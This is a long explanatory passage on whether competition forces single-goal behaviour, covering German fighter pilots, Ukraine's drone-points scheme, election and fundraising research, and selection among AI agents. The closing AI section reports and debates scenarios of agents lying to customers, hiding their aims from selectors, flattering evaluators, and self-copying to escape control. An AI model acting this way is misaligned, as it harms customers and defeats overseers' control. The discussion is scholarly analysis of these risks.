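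To rule out other causes, the researchers also looked for pilots who had done equally well without a mention, and followed their former comrades in the same way. The bulletin named Franz Doerr in June 1944. His old comrade Walter Schuck, who hadn't flown with him for 20 months, had scored 8, 11 and 10 victories in the previous three months and then scored 30. Ernst Weismann had a record like Doerr's but got no mention. His former comrade Franz-Josef Beerenbrock had scored 5, 8 and 17, and then scored 9. Across 72 mentions, former comrades of the pilots the bulletin praised became more successful and more likely to die than former comrades of pilots it passed over.

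The best pilots and the rest reacted differently:

| | Bottom 80% of pilots | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Average victories a month | 0.50 | 2.41 |
| Extra victories a month after a mention | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Risk of dropping out of the records, usually by death | 2.6 times as high | 1.8 times as high (could be chance) |

Among the bottom 80%, victories rose by about half, but the risk rose much more, so on these estimates Germany lost more of these pilots for every aircraft they shot down. By May 1944 it was losing a quarter of its fighter pilots each month and sending out replacements with less than half the flying hours of British and American pilots. Ager and colleagues don't claim to know whether the bulletin helped or harmed the air force overall, because that depends on the cost and quality of the replacements and on how much the culture of scoring motivated everyone.

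At least once, the German air force clearly put its pilots' victory counts ahead of the war effort. During the Battle of Britain, Werner Mölders and Adolf Galland had almost the same number of victories. When Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, called Mölders to Berlin for three days of meetings, Mölders agreed to go only if Galland was grounded for as long. Göring accepted, so neither pilot fought during those three days.

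### Points for drones

Ukraine uses this kind of rivalry to supply its units. Under its Army of Drones Bonus, units upload video of their strikes to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. Specialists check the footage and award points, which the units spend on drones and other equipment in an online store called Brave1 Market. The average order arrives in about 10 days, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators*. The defense ministry also publishes rankings.

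A unit that scores well can buy more drones and score again, much as North, the dye company, grew by reinvesting its profit. The unit may also find recruits more easily, since a soldier quoted in The Lowdown Blog's *Ukraine's 'Army of Drones' Bonus Drives 31% Monthly Increase In Kills* (2026) says newcomers want to join units at the top of the leaderboard. Successful units therefore grow faster than others, but this is controlled selection because the ministry decides what counts as success.

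The ministry changes its criteria often, which addresses Rosen's worry that armies get stuck with an old measure. Killing an infantryman originally earned 3 points, the Ukrainian outlet NV reports, so units went after tanks and rocket launchers. The reward later rose to 12, while destroying a tank earned 40, according to Firstpost. Suppose a crew with one drone left has a 50% chance of killing an infantryman and a 10% chance of destroying a tank. Attacking the tank earns 4 points on average. Attacking the infantryman earns 1.5 under the old rule and 6 under the new one, so the crew switches targets without being ordered to.

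Later changes also followed the fighting. In April 2026 the ministry made killing a drone operator worth twice as much as killing an infantryman. Michael Kofman, a military analyst, said that month that most of the fight was each side's drone units trying to displace the other's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Russia has also been sending faster, jet-powered attack drones. On December 4 the ministry announced that short-range air defense units would earn five times as many points for hitting one as for hitting a propeller-driven model (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*).

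Averre (2026), in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback*, reports that verified drone hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. It's hard to tell how much of the increase came from the points. The store had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November, so units had far more equipment to fight with. Around 95% of drone units had joined the scheme when *More than 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment delivered* (2026) appeared, leaving very few outside it for comparison. A hit also means only that the drone reached its target, which may have survived.

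Video makes it much harder to invent kills than it was in Vietnam, but it biases the count toward results that someone can confirm. One operator told NV that his unit's missions 10 or 15 kilometers behind Russian lines don't count when nobody can. Units also dispute who gets the credit when several weapons hit the same target. Al-Majdalani (2026), in *Gamified War in Ukraine*, warns that crews may waste drones on targets that others have already dealt with, and that the points don't reward slower work such as repair or holding an exposed position. The ministry has since extended the scheme to snipers and army aviation (dev.ua, 2026), whose results are also easy to count.

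Some commanders think the points have distorted how Ukraine fights the war. Gleb Gusev, an editor at the Ukrainian magazine Babel, describes a dispute that began when Ryan O'Leary, a combat commander, blamed setbacks at the front on a fixation with killing infantry, which the points had encouraged. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, replied that the real problem was a lack of resources. Others recalled a remark by Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the former commander-in-chief, that his biggest mistake had been to believe that killing Russia's soldiers would stop it. Checking every video can't settle this argument because, as in Vietnam, an accurate count of the dead is a good measure of progress only if the enemy will eventually be unable or unwilling to replace them.

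Ukraine has also used points to encourage limits on how soldiers fight. Capturing a Russian soldier earns 120 points, ten times as much as killing one, and Al-Majdalani notes that evacuating wounded comrades with a ground robot earns more than hitting an infantry position. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* argues that a well-designed scheme can encourage soldiers to obey the law of war. But the institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) reports concerns that such rewards will make soldiers indifferent to the brutality of war. Britain's defense chief, who watched a drone unit at work, was uncomfortable with what he called the "glamorification of killing", according to Lucorg's *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine ‘kill zone’*.

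Points go to the unit and buy equipment, so a soldier gains little from them personally. In *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War*, Beehner and Poltorakov (2026) think the difference between such points and personal pay matters, and argue that Russia's drone organization Rubicon has damaged discipline by tying money to targets. But Ukraine now pays cash as well. Since June 2026, a group that captures a Russian soldier has shared 100,000 hryvnias (about $2,225), while a confirmed kill in close combat brings 15,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine offers cash rewards for capturing Russian soldiers and close-combat kills*. If one soldier can keep the whole bonus for a kill, he earns more from it than from a capture bonus split equally among seven or more soldiers.

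## Whether elections turn politicians and campaigns into vote maximizers

An election is a more clearly defined contest than a war, with a known date, an official count, and losers who leave office. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, argued that parties choose their policies strictly to gain votes. He compared a government to an entrepreneur who sells policies for votes instead of products for money. In his model, politicians want the income, prestige and power of office, and good policy is a by-product of pursuing them, just as supplying coal to other people is a by-product of a miner's work for a wage.

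Friedman claimed only that firms act as if they maximize profit, but Downs assumed that winning votes really is politicians' one motive, so evidence about what politicians want bears more directly on his theory. Many voters know little about what the parties are doing, which lets some people sway others, and Downs expected a party that wants votes to pay more attention to those influential people.

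### What votes are for

Strom (1990) argues in *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties* that pure vote seekers are unlikely to exist. Votes are useful to party leaders only because they bring office or influence over policy, and parties sometimes give up votes for one of these. His example is the British Labour Party's 1983 platform, which he calls "electorally suicidal". Parties also give up office, for example by leaving a coalition government when they have no chance of joining another.

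How hard a party seeks votes depends on what extra votes will bring it. In a two-party system the winner takes power, so Strom expects parties to seek votes hardest there. With more parties, extra votes may not bring more power. Suppose three parties hold 45, 40 and 15 of the 100 seats in a parliament. Any two of them make a majority, so all three have the same bargaining power. If the next election gives them 51, 41 and 8 seats, the second party gains a seat but loses all its bargaining power, because the first party now has a majority alone.

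Parties also need people to knock on doors. Volunteers often work in return for policies, but the party can deliver those only after it has won, when it no longer needs the volunteers. Volunteers who expect the leaders to break their word may stay at home. Strom argues that leaders therefore give volunteers control over the party's program or over the leaders' own jobs. This makes the promise believable, but it can leave the party with a program that loses votes.

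Like the managers whose known motives changed their rivals' behavior, a party may do better by committing to a second aim, such as policy. But Strom expects leaders to care less about policy if public funding pays for television campaigns and hired professionals, because they then need fewer volunteers.

### When rivals promise the same thing

Suppose an election is decided by how much voters think a town should spend on cleaning its river. Voters choose the candidate whose promise is closer to what they want, and the voter in the middle wants €50 million. Neither candidate cares about holding office, but one personally wants to spend €80 million and the other wants to spend €20 million.

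If the second candidate promises €40 million and the first insists on €80 million, the first loses and the river gets €40 million. She would win by promising €59 million, because that is €9 million from the €50 million the middle voter wants, and her rival's promise is €10 million away. He can then win by promising €42 million, and so on until both promise €50 million. The candidates still disagree, but each behaves like a vote maximizer because losing would give the rival control of the river.

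*On the Role of Imperfect Information in Electoral Politics* (Calvert, 1980) showed that this convergence depends on candidates knowing how people will vote. If they are uncertain and care about policy, they never settle on identical promises. Suppose they know only that the middle voter wants an amount between €40 million and €60 million, with every amount equally likely. The table shows what the first candidate can expect if her rival promises €40 million.

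| Her promise | Her chance of winning | Average spending on the river |
|---|---|---|
| €41 million | 97.5% | €41.0 million |
| €50 million | 75% | €47.5 million |
| €60 million | 50% | €50.0 million |
| €70 million | 25% | €47.5 million |

A candidate who wanted only to win would promise €41 million, but one who wants a clean river promises €60 million and accepts an even chance of losing. Her rival stays at €40 million by the same reasoning.

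She does worse against someone who cares only about office. If he promises €50 million, her best promise for the river is still €60 million, and she wins only one election in four. A party that replaces leaders who lose will therefore tend to end up with leaders who want office more than policy, even if its members joined because they care about the river. This selection of leaders is an example of the argument's premise 4.

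How far the convergence result extends is less certain. Rappaport (1999) credits Calvert with showing that slight changes in the assumptions cause only small departures from full convergence. But Grofman (2004), in *Downs and Two-Party Convergence*, counts more than a dozen assumptions behind the result, including that politics has a single dimension. Duggan and Fey (2004), in *Electoral Competition with Policy-Motivated Candidates*, prove that when candidates who care about policy compete on three or more issues, a stable pair of promises almost never exists.

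### Close races for Congress

The river example also assumes that winners keep their promises. If they don't, voters have no reason to believe a partisan politician who promises moderation, and can only choose between the policies that the two politicians themselves prefer. Lee, Moretti and Butler (2004), in *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?*, tested whether this describes the US House of Representatives, using elections from 1946 to 1995.

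"Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?" starts with 915 races in which the Democrat got between 48% and 52% of the vote. Luck largely decides who wins such close races, so the districts that Democrats barely won should resemble those they barely lost. But the winning party has an advantage at the next election because it already holds the seat. If politicians moderate their positions to win votes, that advantage should let the winning party's next candidate moderate less and force the challenger to moderate more.

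Lee and colleagues measured voting records on a scale from 0 to 100, on which higher scores are more liberal. They then compared three figures:

- In these evenly divided districts, Democrats scored 47.6 points higher than Republicans.
- A party that barely won was 48 percentage points more likely to win the next election than if it had barely lost.
- After that next election, representatives of districts that Democrats had barely won the first time scored 21.2 points higher than representatives of districts they had barely lost.

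The change in who held the seat should by itself produce a gap of about 0.48 × 47.6, or 22.8 points. The actual gap was slightly smaller, so there is no sign that politicians also adjusted their positions to their electoral strength. Many other measures of voting records gave similar results, and FORRT's *Do Voters Affect or Elect Policies?* records a successful replication by Button in 2017.

A pure vote maximizer wouldn't respond to a safer seat either, because in Downs's model such a candidate stays with the middle voter whatever the odds of winning. But if representatives were pure vote maximizers, Democrats and Republicans from evenly divided districts would vote almost alike, and the gap between them is 47.6 points. Together, the two findings suggest that representatives mostly vote for what they or their parties want.

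Voters may still influence politicians when district boundaries change. *How Do Voters Matter?* studies the redistricting that states carried out after the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010. A larger share of Democrats in a district moved its representative's voting to the left, partly because a Democrat was more likely to win and partly because individual representatives changed how they voted. The difference may be that holding a seat makes a politician safer with the same voters, whereas redistricting changes which voters the politician has to please.

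### Governors in their last term

Many American states limit how many terms in a row a governor can serve, so a governor in the last permitted term can't run for reelection. List and Sturm (2006), in *How Elections Matter*, used these limits to study how governors behave without the pressure to win votes.

List and Sturm studied spending on parks, forests, wildlife and other natural resources in 48 states from 1970 to 2000. It made up only about 1.8% of state spending, and most people don't choose a governor because of it, but a small group may care enough to vote on nothing else. In List and Sturm's model, a governor gives this group what it wants if the better chance of re-election outweighs the discomfort of acting against personal conviction. If catering to the group raises that chance by five percentage points in a close race but by only half a point in a landslide, a governor might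 do it in the close race and not in the landslide.

Across all states, spending rose by about 3% when the governor couldn't run again. But List and Sturm found opposite changes when they separated the eight states with the highest membership rates in three big environmental groups from the other forty.

| | Eight greenest states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Change when the governor can't run again, if elections are close | down about 20% | up about 9% |
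| Vote share in the last election at which the change disappears | about 65% | about 70% |

Governors in the green states seem to have spent more than they wanted, and governors elsewhere less. Elections had changed their behavior without changing their values, as falling prices had at the dye works.

Governors in their last term have usually won re-election, so the comparison could reflect which governors voters keep. But voters in green states should tend to keep greener governors, which would raise spending in the last term. Spending in those states fell instead.

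Electoral incentives can affect companies as well as state budgets. *Electoral Incentives and Firm Behavior* (2016) finds that power plants spend less on reducing water pollution when their state has a Democratic governor who can't run again, and that pollution rises. The pattern suggests that these plants respond to weaker enforcement, and that the need to win votes had been limiting pollution.

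These results concern different decisions from those Lee and colleagues studied, which explains why the two seem to conflict. House voting records mostly reflect the main disagreements between the parties, and voters already know where a politician stands on those. List and Sturm assume that politicians never move on the main issue and compete for a few extra votes on secondary ones. If that is right, electoral pressure affects the aims that politicians care about least, or can most easily compromise, well before it affects their main ones.

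### Sentencing before an election

Trial judges in 39 American states have to stand for re-election. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 criminal cases from Pennsylvania in the 1990s and found that judges gave harsher sentences as their elections approached, even though the timing of an election is not supposed to affect a sentence.

Most voters know almost nothing about their local judge, so one publicized case can decide what they think. They are also more likely to notice a sentence that is too short than one that is too long, perhaps because a released prisoner can commit another crime, whereas nobody can see that a prisoner held too long would not have. A judge who wants to keep the job therefore has more reason to fear being too lenient than too harsh, even if voters would dislike both equally.

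Huber and Gordon attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of imprisonment to this effect, an average of roughly one month to six weeks per case. Pennsylvania's sitting judges face no opponent, and voters decide only once every ten years whether to keep them. Even this fairly weak threat was enough to loosen a central limit on what judges will do to stay in office.

*Electoral Connection in Court* finds that judges whose districts were becoming more conservative kept sentencing as before and won re-election less often. If their replacements sentence more as the district prefers, the court's sentences can become harsher even though no judge has changed how they sentence.

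### Primaries that choose losers

American candidates usually have to win a party primary before they can face the other party, and primary voters may want someone quite different from the person most likely to win in November. Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, studied House primaries from 1980 to 2010 in which a more extreme and a more moderate candidate nearly tied. When the extremist won, the party's share of the general election vote was 9 to 13 percentage points lower, and its chance of winning the seat was 35 to 54 points lower.

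Suppose a party's moderate candidate would have a 70% chance of winning the seat and its extremist candidate 30%. A primary voter who understood these odds and saw no value in the other party winning should choose the extremist only if they valued a win by the moderate less than 43% as much as a win by the extremist. Some voters may feel that way, but others probably misjudge the odds or don't think about them.

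Hall's design depends on the two groups of districts being alike before the primary. In *Revising ‘Who Punishes Extremist Nominees?’*, Hall and Thompson (2025) found that this condition had failed in their later study of 2006 to 2014, because districts that narrowly chose extremists already differed in how they had voted for president. The 2015 estimates cover a longer period, and the problem makes their exact size less trustworthy but doesn't overturn them.

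Hall and Snyder compared serious candidates for Congress in primaries and general elections. Extremists did slightly better in primaries, but moderates did enough better in general elections to cancel that advantage. For example, a candidate with a 60% chance in the primary and a 50% chance in the general election would have the same 30% chance of reaching Congress as one with chances of 40% and 75%. Candidates have to win two different sets of voters, and a position that wins one can lose the other, which complicates premise 2, that competition rewards one result.

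### Campaigns that can't see votes

Campaign organizations have fewer reasons than politicians to pursue anything but winning, because they exist for one election and often close the day after. But they can maximize votes only if they can find out what wins votes.

Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments with nine of their own. In a typical experiment, a campaign visited, called or sent mail to randomly chosen voters, and researchers later compared them with voters it had not contacted. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on whom people supported in general elections. Early contact sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded before election day. Campaigns also persuaded people when the opponent held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to identify the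 voters who would care.

Even if campaigns persuade no one, they can still get existing supporters to vote. The experiments provide little evidence about television, but they suggest that campaigns have put a lot of effort into methods that barely work.

One reason is that a useful effect can be too small to notice. Suppose an advertisement raises a candidate's support from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this increase with a simple comparison, a campaign would need about 39,000 people who saw the advertisement and as many who didn't. Asking people beforehand whom they support reduces the number needed, but a small campaign still can't run many such tests.

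Political experience is a poor substitute for testing messages. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, 2024) tested 172 messages on 21 issues and asked more than 1,500 people who work in politics to predict the results. They did barely better than chance. Once the paper adjusted for the public's tendency to overestimate how much any message persuades, the professionals weren't meaningfully better than ordinary people, and the most experienced didn't do noticeably better than the rest.

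*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed an archive of campaigns' own tests from 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements persuaded more people than others, but common theories about what makes an advertisement work did little to predict which ones, and what worked in one election didn't reliably work in another. Campaigns therefore gained more from running experiments than from relying on rules of thumb.

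Testing advertisements helps rich campaigns most. Suppose advertisements win an average of one extra vote per hundred viewers, with a standard deviation of half a vote. If a campaign could test five perfectly and pick the best, it would win about 1.6 extra votes per hundred. Real tests are noisy, so the gain would be smaller. Even so, a campaign with $10 million to spend on advertising might pay $50,000 for the test, while one with only $50,000 would have no money left to run the winning advertisement.

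Selection might improve campaigns even if nobody in them understands why they win, just as Alchian's travelers stayed on the road with gas stations without knowing where it was. But election results are a very noisy measure of campaign quality. Suppose one consultant's clients get an extra percentage point of the vote, a large effect by Kalla and Broockman's standards, while luck moves each result with a standard deviation of five points. In otherwise even races, this consultant wins 58% of the time and a rival wins 50%. After ten races each, the worse consultant will have the better record more than a quarter of the time. Candidates who hire whoever won last time will therefore often copy practices that didn't help win the election.

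A campaign can care only about votes and still be bad at maximizing them. Although it gets one number every hour, it lacks a sound measure linking daily work to victory, the kind Stephen Rosen thought armies needed. In simulated elections between language models, by contrast, researchers can count the votes each message wins.

### Chasing money

A campaign can send two versions of an email in the morning and know by lunch which raised more money, but it may never know which won more votes. Raising money is a reasonable aim because it helps pay for the campaign, but the amount raised is also a measure in the sense of the first section, and a campaign can end up pursuing it instead of votes.

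For *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and political organizations during the 2020 election cycle. Senders commonly used clickbait or outright deception to get their emails opened, such as adding "RE:" to a subject line as if the recipient had written first. A donor who feels tricked may stop opening political email, but most of that loss falls on other senders. Like the fishing crews who copied whoever earned most, each campaign therefore has a reason to use up a shared resource, in this case donors' willingness to open political email.

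Some campaigns ticked a box in advance that turned a single donation into a weekly one. In *Dark defaults*, Posner, Simonov and colleagues (2023) estimated the effect of these boxes by using the different times at which campaigns introduced them before the 2020 election. They estimate that the boxes brought in over $43 million extra and that donors asked for almost $3 million more in refunds. Only weekly donations rose, which suggests that many donors hadn't meant to give every week.

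In 2021 The New York Times reported on one of them, Stacy Blatt, a 63-year-old man with cancer who lived on less than $1,000 a month. He gave Donald Trump's campaign $500, and within 30 days it had taken $3,000. Trump's campaign and the party committees that raised money with it refunded 10.7% of what they collected through their online platform in 2020, while Joe Biden's side refunded 2.2%. The newspaper compared the money to an interest-free loan, because the campaign could spend it before the election and pay it back afterwards. By that account, the boxes may have served the aim of winning quite well, and the campaign relaxed a limit on the means it used to win.

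Some political fundraising puts little money into elections. In *The Mothership Vortex* (2025), the political scientist Adam Bonica traced a network of Democratic fundraising committees around the consulting firm Mothership Strategies. Since 2018 the committees had raised about $678 million from individual donors. About $159 million went to the firm, and $11 million, or 1.6%, went to candidates, their campaigns or the national party committees. Committees can also spend money on candidates' behalf, but much of the rest paid for more fundraising.

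Voters can't remove a fundraising committee. It survives if it raises more than it spends on asking, whether its candidates win or lose, so competition rewards it for raising money. It is the donors who confuse money with votes. They give to win elections but can't easily see where the money goes, much like customers who can't tell which dye factory cleans its water.

### Advertisements made with AI

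By one count, campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Nieman Lab's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads...* (November 2026), which cites the journalism organization Poynter. That is over 3,000 times as much as in 2024, partly because spending in 2024 was at most about $62,000.

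Many of these advertisements were harmless. Fortune reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads...* (October 2026) that some used AI in place of stock footage. Others were deepfakes, including a monologue that a Texas Senate candidate never gave. By October 11, researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, more than 70% of which didn't disclose the use of AI. An undisclosed use can be harmless, so that figure doesn't measure how often campaigns lie.

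Nobody yet knows whether the advertisements won votes. Campaigns may have adopted them just because they are cheap and quick to make, which is reason enough if a campaign can't tell which of its messages work. The speed of the change suggests that campaigns adapted, since two years is too short for elections to have eliminated the ones that didn't use them.

However, groups affiliated with the Republicans produced about 90% of the AI-made advertisements. Democrats were competing in the same elections, but the pressure to win hadn't yet forced them to follow. They may have expected a backlash, disliked the technology, or been slower to learn it. A Democrat who lost narrowly to an opponent with AI-made advertisements now has a reason to try them in 2028, whether or not the advertisements decided the race.

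## Who does the selecting among AI agents

The campaigns that bought AI-made advertisements in 2026 were choosing among AI products, and their spending helps determine which products companies keep developing. People make similar choices at several stages of an AI agent's development and use. If all these choices reward the same result, competition may push agents toward a single objective, as it supposedly does with firms, but it may not if the people choosing want several things and are able to insist on them.

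### Four points of selection

Most agents have two makers, a developer and an operator. The developer trains the model, a huge set of numbers called parameters that determine how the software responds. The operator, such as a dye works that wants a sales agent, then adds a prompt (written instructions), tools such as an email account, and sometimes a memory of earlier work. The times in this table are rough.

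| Point of selection | What varies | What carries over | Who sets the criterion | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Responses to a task | Changes to the parameters | The developer | Seconds to hours |
| Release | Candidate models | Parameters, data, methods | The developer, within the law | Weeks to months |
| Purchase | Rival products | Features that developers keep or copy | Customers | Months |
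| Operation | Prompts, memories, tools | Copied files | The operator | Minutes to weeks |

During training, the developer's software scores the model's responses and adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Only one model is changing, so this is closer to adaptation than to selection. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) describes how some researchers keep populations of agents, alter them and select among the variants. In either case, the people who design the scores set the criterion.

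Operators can select among agents much faster than customers or developers' release teams can. Prompts, memories, tools, code and adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves) can all persist from one version of an agent to the next (Rana and Singh, 2026, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*). Market performance can then determine which versions last.

Suppose a dye factory runs 20 sales agents on one model, each with a different prompt. Every Friday the owner deletes the five prompts that earned the least and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the five that earned the most. Some prompts tell the agent to mention that the red dye fades in sunlight. If those agents sell less, the warning may disappear within weeks, although the owner never decided to hide the problem.

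### Why weaker limits might win

The AI safety researcher Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will fill the world with selfish agents:

1. Agents will differ in their goals, their abilities and the limits their users set.
2. New agents will resemble successful old ones. This holds even for a model trained from scratch, because developers reuse the designs and data that worked.
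3. Some agents will spread more than others, so AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions.
4. Companies that hand more decisions to agents and check them less will outcompete the rest, which leaves people with less control over which agents spread.
5. Agents with weaker limits will do better because they have more options.

By "selfish" Hendrycks means behavior that spreads an agent's own information at others' expense, whether or not the agent intends it. The agent need only act as if it were maximizing that spread. As an example of a weaker limit, he describes a company that replaces an agent's rule "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent under the second rule may obey the law nearly all the time, but it can take the rare opportunity that an agent under the first rule must pass up.

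Extra options help only an agent that uses them well. Suppose an agent gains €50 for its operator each time it lies about the dye, and a lie that is discovered costs the operator €600. If one lie in 13 is discovered, the other 12 earn just enough to cover the cost. An agent caught more often than that does worse than one that never lies. More capable agents should judge the risk better, so the advantage of a weak limit probably grows as agents improve. That advantage shrinks if customers can check which agents are unable to lie and prefer to deal with those.

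### Selection by people who look ahead

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets these conditions, but breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience. People often kill a dog that attacks them or prevent it from breeding.

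Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich accept this but reply that the difference is crucial to which traits spread. They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and by that standard AI systems are domesticated. Domestication doesn't make them safe, since an army could select them for being lethal.

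They also doubt that competition must stop developers from selecting AI agents for desirable traits. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer, thanks to better engineering, regulation and passengers who avoid dangerous airlines. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the company's bankruptcy. But airline passengers have an unusually good reason to reward safety, because their own lives are at risk. A dye works that buys an AI sales agent may profit from the agent's lies while other people are harmed.

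Darwin used the term "unconscious selection" for a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, in which a breeder who keeps favoring certain animals changes the breed without planning to. The owner of the dye works does the same with prompts. He deliberately selects them for profit, but he didn't choose the silence about fading that came with it, because a selector can only guard against the traits he thinks to check.

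A clever agent might also work out what its selectors want and hide its own aims. Boudry and Friederich answer that the agent would already need selfish aims to do this, so the hiding can't explain how selection made it selfish. That is a fair objection to Hendrycks's argument. But training could produce selfish aims in some other way, and selection would then fail to remove them if the agent hid them well. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, and say only that a resulting catastrophe wouldn't be Darwinian.

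### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute moved to the scientific journal *PNAS* in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where selection is controlled, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where it arises in an open environment and control erodes. They warn that selfish copying in ecosystems reliably produces cheating and parasitism, even among very simple programs such as those in Tierra, a digital world where programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time.

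*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, objects to comparing AI with domesticated dogs. Breeding a cow for more milk doesn't make her harder to keep in a field, but developers select AI for intelligence, which it could use to escape their control. The paper explains that imperfect control makes this worse by favoring whatever can evade it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. If a filter stops 999 of 1,000 self-copying programs, all later copies descend from the one that got through.

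Boudry points out in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess programs now far outplay the best humans and are no harder to control than before. This is weak evidence about agents, because skill at chess doesn't help a program deceive its owner. The skills an agent uses to negotiate, write software and manage accounts could help it do so.

Boudry's answer about the number of selectors is stronger. Müller and colleagues objected that users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which AI systems spread, so nobody is in charge. Boudry replies that thousands of people bred dogs and crops without central direction, and that their different tastes produced many breeds instead of one. This challenges premise 2, that competition rewards a single result. His reply is less reassuring where the selectors all want the same thing, as businesses using agents to make money often do.

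*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, July 2026) argues that even careful breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a model fails disastrously once in 100,000 tasks, a developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no such failure. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about ten times a day. *Reply to Boudry* also reports that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in the computers that hosted them. That ability could let uncontrolled selection begin, even though evolution didn't produce it.

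In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders didn't know how genes worked either. He also denies that deception by a language model is like deception in nature, because the model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who argues that selection in AI development acts on parameters, designs and training procedures instead of on whole systems struggling to survive. That may describe training, but it doesn't cover selection by operators. At the dye works, a prompt that deceives customers spreads because it deceives them, even though the spread of the underlying model doesn't depend on the deception.

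Both sides agree that self-copying AI in the wild would be dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing it. He expects some to escape eventually anyway, but thinks defenders would contain it much as they contain computer viruses. Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of each agent's ancestry so regulators can tell when a product has become a lineage.

### Pleasing the selector

Selection can also cause harm without producing selfish agents. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI has no reason to want to dominate people, because selection favors whatever people find useful. The more likely result is sycophancy, or slavishly pleasing users. The paper cites cases of people who became psychotic or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions or despair.

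*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) examines AIs that design their own successors while people still decide which designs get computing power. Selection then favors deception if deceiving people wins an AI more copies than its real usefulness would. Suppose people rate one design 10 for the work it does. Another earns 9 for its work but gets 2 extra points by making the work look better than it is. The second design spreads because its total rating is higher, at 11.

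Objective criteria reduce this risk, because flattery can't change the result of a test that checks whether software runs. They don't help when agents deceive someone other than the evaluator. For example, profit is a fairly objective criterion for the dye works' agents, but lying to customers can increase it.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) also models selection among AI, in this case AI whose reproduction depends on people returning its favors. Selection can favor AI that sometimes benefits people and sometimes serves itself, because this mixture can grow faster in the long run than either extreme, much as a gambler may do better by staking only part of his money. Mixed behavior can therefore serve a single result, growth. If people don't direct their rewards accurately enough to the AI that helped them, selection favors no helpfulness at all.

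### Whether developers can afford to be choosy

A breeder can select for gentleness only if he can afford to sell smaller animals. AI developers face a similar tradeoff, because they could use the staff and computing power that make a model safer to release the next one sooner instead.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how firms divide resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, and safety work lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

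Firms may keep racing to build AGI even when they expect it to leave them worse off. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AGI brings the winner a prize of 100, and a 20% chance that it causes a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100, including those that stayed out. Two equal firms each have a half chance of winning the prize, so each expects 40 − 20 = 20. Five equal firms each expect 16 − 20 = −4, so they would all prefer that nobody built it. But a firm that drops out while the others continue expects −20, so it is better off staying in.

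In this example the prospects turn negative with more than four firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number in their model, where the danger itself also grows with the number of firms. Giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer when the number of firms is below that threshold and more dangerous when it is above. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that a firm that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too. The benefit comes from how rivals respond, as it did with the dye works whose managers had known motives.

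These results depend on how the race works. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, presents a model in which the danger comes from having at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, but may also hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments. All three models are theoretical, so they show how competition could make developers less careful without measuring whether it has.

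The policy analyst Will Rinehart, whom Boudry cites, argues that competition pushes developers toward better-aligned models, meaning ones that do what people intend. Models have scored better on alignment tests over time, and companies that want to release products have good reason to improve their alignment tools. The argument is plausible for faults that customers notice, since a business won't keep paying for a coding agent that deletes its files.

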